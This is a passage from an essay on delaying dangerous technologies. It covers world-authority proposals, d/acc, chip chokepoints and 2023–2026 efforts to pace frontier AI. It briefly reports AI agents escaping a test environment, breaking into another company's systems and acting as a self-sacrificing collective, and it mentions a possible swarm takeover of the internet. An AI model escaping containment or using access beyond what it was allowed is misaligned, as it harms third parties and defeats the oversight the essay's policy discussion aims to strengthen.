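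The usual safeguard is to give the authority a narrow remit and make every ban expire unless somebody renews it. This is sensible, but renewal can become routine. Egypt declared a state of emergency after President Sadat's assassination in 1981, and its parliament kept renewing it for about thirty years.

Governments have built nearly all weapons of mass destruction, so they are also an odd choice to protect the world from them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill almost everyone on Earth, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about a dozen people. The Soviet germ weapons programme was far larger than anything the cult could manage. A world authority would have powerful AI for watching people from the start, and possibly Bostrom's reserve of nuclear bombs. It might search for more black balls to stay ahead of rebels.

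Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks that giving central authorities more power does not protect people from dangers those authorities create. In *d/acc* (2025) he argues that militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and that governments exempt their own militaries from safety rules by default. He also notes that research funded by several governments may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

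Defenders of a world authority can reply that states built these weapons because they feared other states, and that a single authority would have no foreign rivals. That would remove the biggest motive for building them, but civil wars could still happen, and China's Taiping Rebellion in the nineteenth century killed some 20 million people. Countries might also fight a world war over whether to create the authority.

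### One authority, one experiment

In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an American drug regulator, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that was already on sale in West Germany and Britain. By the time the manufacturer withdrew it in late 1961, the drug had caused severe deformities in about 10,000 babies, very few of them American. If one office had decided for the whole world, it would have been right or wrong for everybody, and people could not have compared their results with those of a country that had decided differently.

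Countries can compare the results of different policies because a mistake mostly harms the country that makes it. If a germ spreads everywhere, no unharmed country is left for comparison. A world authority could therefore leave medicines, crops and most other inventions to national governments, and deal only with harms that cross borders and can't be undone. That would preserve most of the benefits of letting countries choose different policies. But someone would have to decide which technologies the authority covers, and its officials would have an interest in covering more of them.

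### Who would speak for humanity

Even an authority that used its power well would have to justify why anyone should obey it. The first council under the MIRI draft would consist of the United States and China, which together have about a fifth of the world's people. The UN General Assembly includes almost every country, but it gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Weighting votes by population would let a few large countries outvote all the others, and some of the governments voting have never won a free election.

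A delay could be good or bad for people in poorer countries. Many of them die young of diseases that better technology could treat, so *c*, the share of benefits lost in each year of waiting in the small model, could be unusually high for them. But they also tend to get new medicines last. Effective combinations of HIV drugs came into use in rich countries in 1996 and reached few Africans until nearly a decade later. A country in this position may gain little from a new technology at first, yet share fully in a worldwide catastrophe. Its government could reasonably demand a guaranteed share of the benefits before agreeing to start or end a delay. Poor countries won a similar bargain in the Montreal Protocol.

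Future generations can't demand anything, and both supporters and opponents of delay claim to speak for them. Supporters want to make sure that future people exist, while opponents want to leave them richer and healthier. In September 2024 the members of the UN adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which commits governments to take the long-term effects of their decisions into account. Campaigners can cite it when a government ignores those effects, but it isn't legally binding and gives nobody the right to object on future people's behalf.

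Israel went further in 2001, when it appointed a commissioner for future generations who could delay a bill by asking for time to examine it. Parliament let the office lapse after one five-year term, partly because some members thought it had too much power to interfere.

Citizens' assemblies are a more direct way to find out what people want. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, let them question experts, and ask them for recommendations. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In 2021 the Global Assembly brought together 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, to discuss climate change.

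An assembly of this kind could help with the first of the three missing things, an agreed aim. It could report how much risk informed people with no commercial interest in the technology would accept, and how long they would wait. It would need to be larger than 100 people, because a 55 to 45 vote in a group that size is weak evidence of what billions would choose. It could not supply the other two. The Irish assembly had an effect because a parliament called a referendum and the state carried out the result, and there is no world parliament to do the same.

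### Building the defences first

One useful approach that doesn't need a worldwide decision is Bostrom's "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It can help even if people eventually invent everything possible, because it still matters whether a weapon or the defence against it comes first.

Slowing a dangerous technology takes more cooperation than speeding up a protective one. A single foundation can pay for better air filters or disease monitoring without asking anyone's permission, but if one group holds back a dangerous technology, others may carry on developing it. Bostrom would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because it could make bombs easier to build. Critics reply that law-abiding power companies would obey such a ban while secret weapons programmes ignored it, so the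 ban might mostly stop the peaceful uses. Regulators who can't tell which research is dangerous may also delay protective research.

Some of these critics would speed up everything. They assume every dangerous invention has an antidote, and argue that more researchers working at once are more likely to find the invention and its antidote together. The effect is small. Suppose people will make 1,000 inventions in random order, including one weapon and its antidote. If they make one invention at a time, the antidote has a 50 percent chance of coming before the weapon. If they make ten at a time, the chance that it comes before the weapon or in the same batch is about 50.5 percent.

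Their better argument is that faster research shortens the gap between the weapon and the antidote. If the gap would normally be twenty years, doubling the speed of all research would cut it to ten. But a germ could kill billions of people in much less time, and the weapon would also arrive sooner. Doubling the speed of vaccine research alone would do more good.

Nielsen doubts that companies will pay for enough protection without help. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) proposes "coceleration", which means speeding up safety along with technical power, including kinds of safety that the market won't supply or may even oppose.

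Buterin's version is called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He introduced it in a 2023 essay that, according to Fortune (2023), responded to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin agrees with building defences first, but adds the condition that they should not depend on giving central authorities more power. He thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, as in Switzerland, and that people end up ruled by the strongest where attack is easy.

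He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. People carry pocket testers that detect the virus in the air, buildings routinely filter their air, and any modern clinic can make the vaccine from public instructions. About 60 percent of people follow the advice to wear masks or stay at home, and the disease dies out in two months. Such defences can work even if many people ignore the advice. If each patient would normally infect three others and filters cut that to one and a half, masks and isolation need to prevent only a little over a third of the remaining infections for the disease to die out.

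The idea has attracted some money. 80,000 Hours reported that Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, had launched a programme inspired by Buterin's essay.

Buterin opposes a general slowdown because delay does harm and because whoever cheats most will get ahead. He concedes that restraint can work for a while, as it has in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The objection he found most compelling was that building all these defences might take fifty years, while some people expected superintelligence in about six. He answers that the law should first make people pay for harm done by their own AI or by an AI that hijacks their equipment. If that isn't enough, he would accept a brief worldwide pause.

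### Limits at a few chokepoints

A chokepoint is something that a dangerous project needs and only a few suppliers can provide. Bostrom's example is machines that make DNA to order. Governments could let a small number of closely monitored companies run these machines and sell DNA to everyone else, so that fewer people could make a dangerous germ in private. This would be somewhat less convenient for most researchers, but it wouldn't require anyone to wear a surveillance camera.

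Buterin's pause would also work through a chokepoint. Like the licensed chips that Aguirre proposes, industrial AI chips would need regular permission to keep running, in the form of weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them not linked to any military. The pause is meant to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical time, with laptops and phones exempt. Because the signatures would work for every industrial chip or for none, the signers could not favour a friend or punish one rival. But any one of them could stop all the chips by withholding its signature, and a country that relied on AI less than its rivals might welcome that.

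The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a longer delay, called Plan A, in which the United States and China hold back superintelligence until 2040. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and eventually either government could halt the chips. Opponents called this a global panopticon. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that American factories and pharmacies already follow similar rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, and that the paperwork frustrates doctors and patients but hasn't created a police state. The chip rules would not cover existing phones and laptops, because training one leading AI system on such devices would take an estimated 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world.

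Alexander admits that Plan A has drawbacks. After 2030, companies could no longer train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. If people began buying far more computers, governments might have to tax the machines or require them to use chips that can't train AI.

The plan's supporters also want to prevent a dictatorship, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would spread power across more companies and countries. Developers would have to publish their methods, and medium-sized countries would get a share of the computing power. By 2035 the planners expect about ten companies, in three to six countries, to have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. Alexander argues that without a plan, one company might win the race and leave everyone else with very little say.

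He worries, though, that a government might adopt the controls and drop the sharing. Other critics think this is almost inevitable, because anyone with the power to carry out Plan A could instead carry out a version that suits them better. That seems too pessimistic, since governments sometimes accept limits on themselves, but the risk is a good reason to put the sharing and the controls into force at the same time.

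### Which dangers the alternatives would miss

Protective technology would probably help most when the danger comes from many people each doing a little harm, as in Bostrom's "worse global warming" case. People don't need to be altruistic to stop burning coal if clean energy costs less. Chokepoints can also help if only a few companies make the harmful product, as with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but they help much less when the harm comes from cutting down trees.

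Protective measures have mixed results when a few powerful states are tempted to attack first. Submarines that are harder to find make a surprise attack less attractive. A missile shield could have the opposite effect, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike. Closer surveillance of citizens does nothing to restrain their government, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on states with firm control over their people. Limits on a key material could help, but the rival governments would have to agree to them.

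If a technology has a flaw that nobody suspects, neither approach offers much protection. Regulators can't restrict a danger they haven't noticed, and an invention meant as a defence could itself contain the flaw. A world government would have the same problem. Independent checks of the calculations might help, and so might testing the technology on a small scale first, where possible.

The alternatives are weakest against mass destruction that almost anyone could cause. Air filters and vaccines might protect people from a home-made germ, but they can't stop a nuclear explosion. Controls on equipment would gain some time only if the weapon needed a special machine, rather than just glass, metal and a battery. Nielsen thinks people may one day find "recipes for ruin" that no defence can stop. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers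 logically possible but implausible. He takes self-copying machines that are easy to make and hard to stop more seriously. Once such a recipe was public, only something like Bostrom's panopticon could contain it, so the best protection would be to avoid the research that leads to it.

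## Artificial intelligence: attempts to slow it, 2023 to 2026

By 2026 many of the people building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, were asking for some way to slow its development. Deciding whether to delay AI is harder than it was for recombinant DNA or human cloning, because AI combines a possible catastrophe with enormous profits and a rivalry between great powers.

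Attempts to slow AI differ in how firmly they commit anyone. Open letters and declarations commit nobody. A company can drop a voluntary promise if it changes its mind, but a binding rule would still apply to it.

### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

The March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause collected more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if AI companies did not quickly agree to one.

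No government imposed a pause, and the companies carried on. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. Musk had registered his own AI company in the same month as the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore, for its own reasons, have done roughly what the signatories wanted, but nobody outside the company could check.

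Before a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China, voluntarily promised to decide how much risk was too much, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. This is nominally a promise to delay, but each company sets its own limit and judges for itself whether a model has reached it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a much shorter statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

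The 2025 statement has a clearer aim than the 2023 letter because it gives conditions for ending the ban instead of an arbitrary number of months. But it names nobody to judge whether scientists agree or the public approves. The organisers of the 2015 conference on heritable gene editing made the same omission. No government adopted the ban.

### Anthropic's warning and the July petition

The first push of 2026 to slow AI came from Anthropic, an AI company that would itself have to slow down. *When AI builds itself*, which it published in June, describes how much of the work of building AI is now done by AI. By May, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. Anthropic concedes that counting lines of code exaggerates the gain.

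Better evidence comes from a test the company repeats with every new model. It gives Claude a program that trains a small AI system, and Claude has to make the program run as fast as possible while still producing correct results. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. People were still better at deciding which problems were worth working on. If AI learned to do that too, it could design its own successor, which could design the next one, a process called recursive self-improvement.

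Anthropic concluded that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development." The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes this line and doubts that it is serious, since a pause would be convenient for a company already taking in billions of dollars. Other readers disagreed about the danger itself. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* covers the sceptics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the company understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them.

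In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Altman called it the first safety incident he had felt physically, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Amodei was alarmed that the agents behaved like a fanatical collective, with some sacrificing themselves so that the group could succeed. He thought a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

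Employees of the leading companies published their petition on 28 July, about a week after the incident. It launched with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon had 1,171. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Support from insiders was the biggest difference from 2023, when, as Huxiu points out, the people calling for a pause were mostly outside the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the petition. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, objected the same day that talk of doom and centralised control was the greater danger.

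*Pacing the Frontier* asked only for the tools to slow AI development in case people needed them, so someone who thinks AI should go faster today could sign it in good conscience. News reports made the petition sound stronger than it was. ABC7, for example, reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that the employees were urging the US government to slow AI development.

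The petition concerned one of the three things the world lacks, the means to slow down. It did not say what level of danger should trigger a slowdown or who should decide when that level had been reached. Two weeks earlier, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had come closer to saying who should decide when he proposed an international organisation, led by the United States, that could slow the whole industry if necessary.

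### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei went further than the petition and said that companies should slow down now. He used "pacing" to mean taking long enough over each advance to make the models safe, and having outsiders confirm it, rather than halting training.

His plan has three steps. First, every frontier company gives a team of independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Banks already work alongside resident government supervisors in a similar way. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

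Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step, letting evaluators in, without waiting for anyone else. This step is the easiest to take alone because it doesn't oblige a company to slow down. The other steps depend on it, since companies in a stag hunt will wait only if they can see that their rivals are waiting.

The second step may break the competition laws that protect customers from cartels, because it would have competitors agree to release better products more slowly. So even if the companies all wanted to slow down, they couldn't safely arrange it in private. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination would need government support for this reason.

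Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the plan within hours (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagreed, and the US administration called the whole thing a hoax. The quick support is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the companies would keep waiting once their rivals had stopped waiting.

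In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) asks why an AI company should set the pace at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks the industry should not police itself, however sincere its leaders are.

### A week at the United Nations

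World leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly nine days after Amodei's essay. By then the UN had two bodies devoted to AI, which the Assembly had created in 2025 and which have no power to give orders. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss it.

On Monday 21 September the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). The same day, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. On Tuesday António Guterres, in his last address to the Assembly as secretary-general, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

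On Wednesday the Security Council, the only UN body that could in principle order a worldwide delay, heard from Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The executives wanted international cooperation, common standards for testing models, and better disclosure of incidents. Bengio, the scientific panel's vice-chair, went further, telling the Council that the companies themselves admit the risk of catastrophe and that governments should require developers of frontier AI to obtain a licence (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

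The meeting was remarkable because the people building AI told the UN Security Council that the technology might become uncontrollable, but it was only a briefing. The United States has a veto in the Council, and its president had ruled out an international scheme the day before.

The 22-country declaration shows how far governments had agreed on an aim. Almost everyone, including the executives racing to build AI, wants it to stay under human control. But people disagree about how large a risk of losing control is acceptable, which is the part of the aim that would determine whether to delay.

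### A hotline and an accord

Three days after the Council meeting, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

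The channel could be useful in an emergency. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would need to learn quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. But the channel deals with incidents after they happen and does nothing to slow development. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a similar hotline for nuclear crises in 1963 and kept building warheads for more than twenty years afterward.

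Hopes that the channel would lead to something bigger soon faded. On 2 October, less than a week after the announcement, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The two countries had another opportunity in November, when China hosted the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen, but when Amodei applauded progress at the end of that month, he was still referring to the hotline announced in September.

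Trump preferred an arrangement with the companies. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name he now wanted everyone to use for AI. Under the accord, companies that train frontier models should have four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other people's systems;
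- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor who checks them again;
- a committee of the company's board that receives all the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

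The outside auditors are an improvement on Seoul, where each company assessed its own compliance. But under the accord, a committee of each company's directors makes the final decision, and a company that ignored its auditors would face no penalty beyond embarrassment. The accord also has no terms on how fast companies develop AI. On the same day, OpenAI presented several new products, including a more independent personal assistant, while The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began breaking into other systems.

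### A speed limit

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would bind every company at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, rather than waiting until they sell it. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block a release or a training run. Evaluators would work inside every company. Developers could not pass certain levels of capability unless safety improved to match. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to build the next one.

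The wait is the newest of these ideas because it directly targets recursive self-improvement. Parekh notes that Amodei proposes a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. During those two weeks, its staff may use the new model for safety and security work but not for research that would make later models more capable.

If a company has to wait *w* days before using a new model for research, and then takes *T* days to produce the next one, it can produce 365/(*T* + *w*) generations of models a year.

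| Days to produce the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait makes little difference while a generation takes four months. If AI sped up research so much that a generation took a week, the same wait would cut the number of generations by two thirds, and a 90-day wait would cut it by more than nine tenths. The rule is therefore weak now but would be much stronger in the runaway that Amodei fears.

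These figures make the rule look somewhat better than it is. Researchers keep working during the wait, because they can still use the previous model. The company also decides whether a model "advances the frontier", so it could release a series of small improvements and never have to wait.

At the same time, Anthropic postponed the first and longest stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It also moved dozens of technical staff from work on capabilities to work on safety and security, with more than a hundred others to follow. Amodei described these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

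### What actually slowed

The postponed training run is the only delay in this section with dates. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up almost half its lead.

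A six-week delay at one company slows the technology as a whole much less. According to Anthropic's June figures, the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months, which means it grows by about 27 percent in six weeks. Even if every company had joined in, the delay would have postponed only that much progress, and no other company announced that it would join.

Pausing releases may do little to slow the dangerous work, which is building more capable models. Customers have to wait and the company loses revenue, but its researchers can keep using the unreleased model to build a better one. Moving a hundred skilled people off capabilities research could well slow this work more, though nobody outside Anthropic can measure by how much.

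The overall trend points the other way. Anthropic says the length of those tasks had earlier been doubling only every seven months, so progress had sped up by June. The June figures are too early to show any effect of the petition or the accord, but in September, about six weeks after the petition, Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since the summer.

| Attempt | Kind | Agreed aim | Body entitled to decide | Means to enforce |
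|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of 2023 | Talk | A six-month stop | None | None |
| Statement of 2025 | Talk | A ban with conditions for lifting it | None | None |
| July 2026 petition | Talk | Having the option to slow | None | Requested, not supplied |
| 22-country declaration | Talk | Human control | None | None |
| US–China channel | Agreement between governments | Handling incidents | None | Some exchange of information |
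| White House Accord | Voluntary promise | Safe operation, at any speed | Each company's board | Auditors without penalties |
| Anthropic's steps | Voluntary promise, partly carried out | Time for safety work | Anthropic | Evaluators inside one company |

The European Union, California and New York have binding rules on AI, but none of these rules limits the pace of development. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine those who don't. California and New York require some disclosure. Each place has a body entitled to decide and a penalty for disobeying it, but the legislators aimed to make development safer.

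An American court could in principle go further by ordering a company to stop and punishing it if it disobeyed. But the judge would need a basis in existing law. Laws against unfair business practices, for example, exist to protect consumers and competitors, so a judge would have to interpret them very broadly to decide how much risk humanity should take. The order would also bind only companies within the court's jurisdiction, which probably would not include a Chinese laboratory.

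### The case against slowing down

American officials' most common objection to a pause concerns China. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent dismissed a pause because he was sure that the Chinese would not join in. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build it first. Parekh reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A six-week delay by all of them would use up 12 to 23 percent of that lead.

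His answer is to slow down only as far as the American lead allows, and to protect that lead by restricting the sale of chips to China. These policies conflict, because Washington would be asking Beijing to trust it over a slowdown while trying to keep China behind. But if the lead were as fragile as Bessent fears, the American companies would also need strong security, because a thief who copied a finished model would erase the lead almost immediately. Anthropic postponed its training run partly to prevent such a theft.

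The second objection is that sick people can't wait. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, so if the whole world waited six weeks longer for a technology that ended disease and ageing, about seven million more people would die. If only one company delays, the technology arrives at almost the same time, so the delay harms fewer people but also adds less safety.

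Other critics suspect the motives of the companies that want to slow down. Rules that slow development can help a leading company keep its lead or give one that has slipped behind time to catch up. Huxiu mentions critics who saw the July petition as an attempt by leaders losing their advantage to change the rules. Karpf saw Amodei's September plan as coming from the winner. The two accusations can't both be true of the same company at the same time, and it is a little too easy to find a selfish motive for any position.

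Anthropic's behaviour is some evidence against the cynical reading, because a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would have had no reason to delay its own training first. The evidence isn't conclusive, because investors evidently value a reputation for caution. Anthropic's shares had started trading less than two weeks before the November essay, and they rose by about 8 percent on the morning it appeared.

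Amodei would say that this is how his strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", is supposed to work. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This may spread practices that attract staff and require little sacrifice, such as publishing safety research. It seems less likely to spread a delay, since a company that copied the six-week wait would lose ground to any rival that didn't.

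The first response to the November proposals fits that doubt. Other chief executives had praised Amodei's September plan within hours. After he added dates and a draft law, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found "a chilly reception outside Anthropic." She wrote this only a day after the essay came out, so rivals may still come to support the proposals.

### The case that this is far too weak

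Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls at the UN for pacing but thought they missed the urgency. He thinks the companies have already lost control of their products and shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves. He wants every country to require one license to develop an AI system and another to release it, to make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and to halt recursive self-improvement. He also wants countries to bar from their markets any company that can't meet basic safety requirements.

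The last of these demands is the most practical, because it doesn't need a world body. The countries behind the Montreal Protocol used trade in the same way. A company that expected to lose its European customers would have a strong reason to comply, even if the White House disagreed. But market access gives a government much less influence over research that a company keeps to itself. If a laboratory used its best model only to build the next one, the Europeans would have no product to ban until the laboratory was ready to sell one.

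Aguirre's stricter halt would avoid the weakness of Anthropic's 14-day rule, which lets the company continue once the period ends, but it would be harder to check. An inspector would have to find out what thousands of researchers and their AI assistants were working on. Under Anthropic's rule, an evaluator inside the company only has to confirm that one model was not used for one kind of work during the 14 days.

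Lifland and Häggström, who want a full stop or a slowdown lasting many years, can fairly say that all of 2026's efforts together delayed one company by about six weeks. Supporters of small steps can reply that in the same year outside evaluators began working inside a frontier company, a channel to Beijing opened and a law was drafted. None of these existed in 2023, and they can argue that a longer delay would need all three.

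### What the public thinks

For several years, surveys have found more Americans worried about AI than excited by it.

Worry about AI doesn't amount to support for any particular delay. Someone can worry about lost jobs, false videos or the electricity that data centres use, and have no opinion about superintelligence. A general question about worry also doesn't show what people would give up for a slower pace, or whether they would still want it if China carried on.

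People in much of Asia tend to be more hopeful about AI than people in Europe and North America. A government that proposed a worldwide delay would therefore have to persuade many people who are looking forward to the technology.
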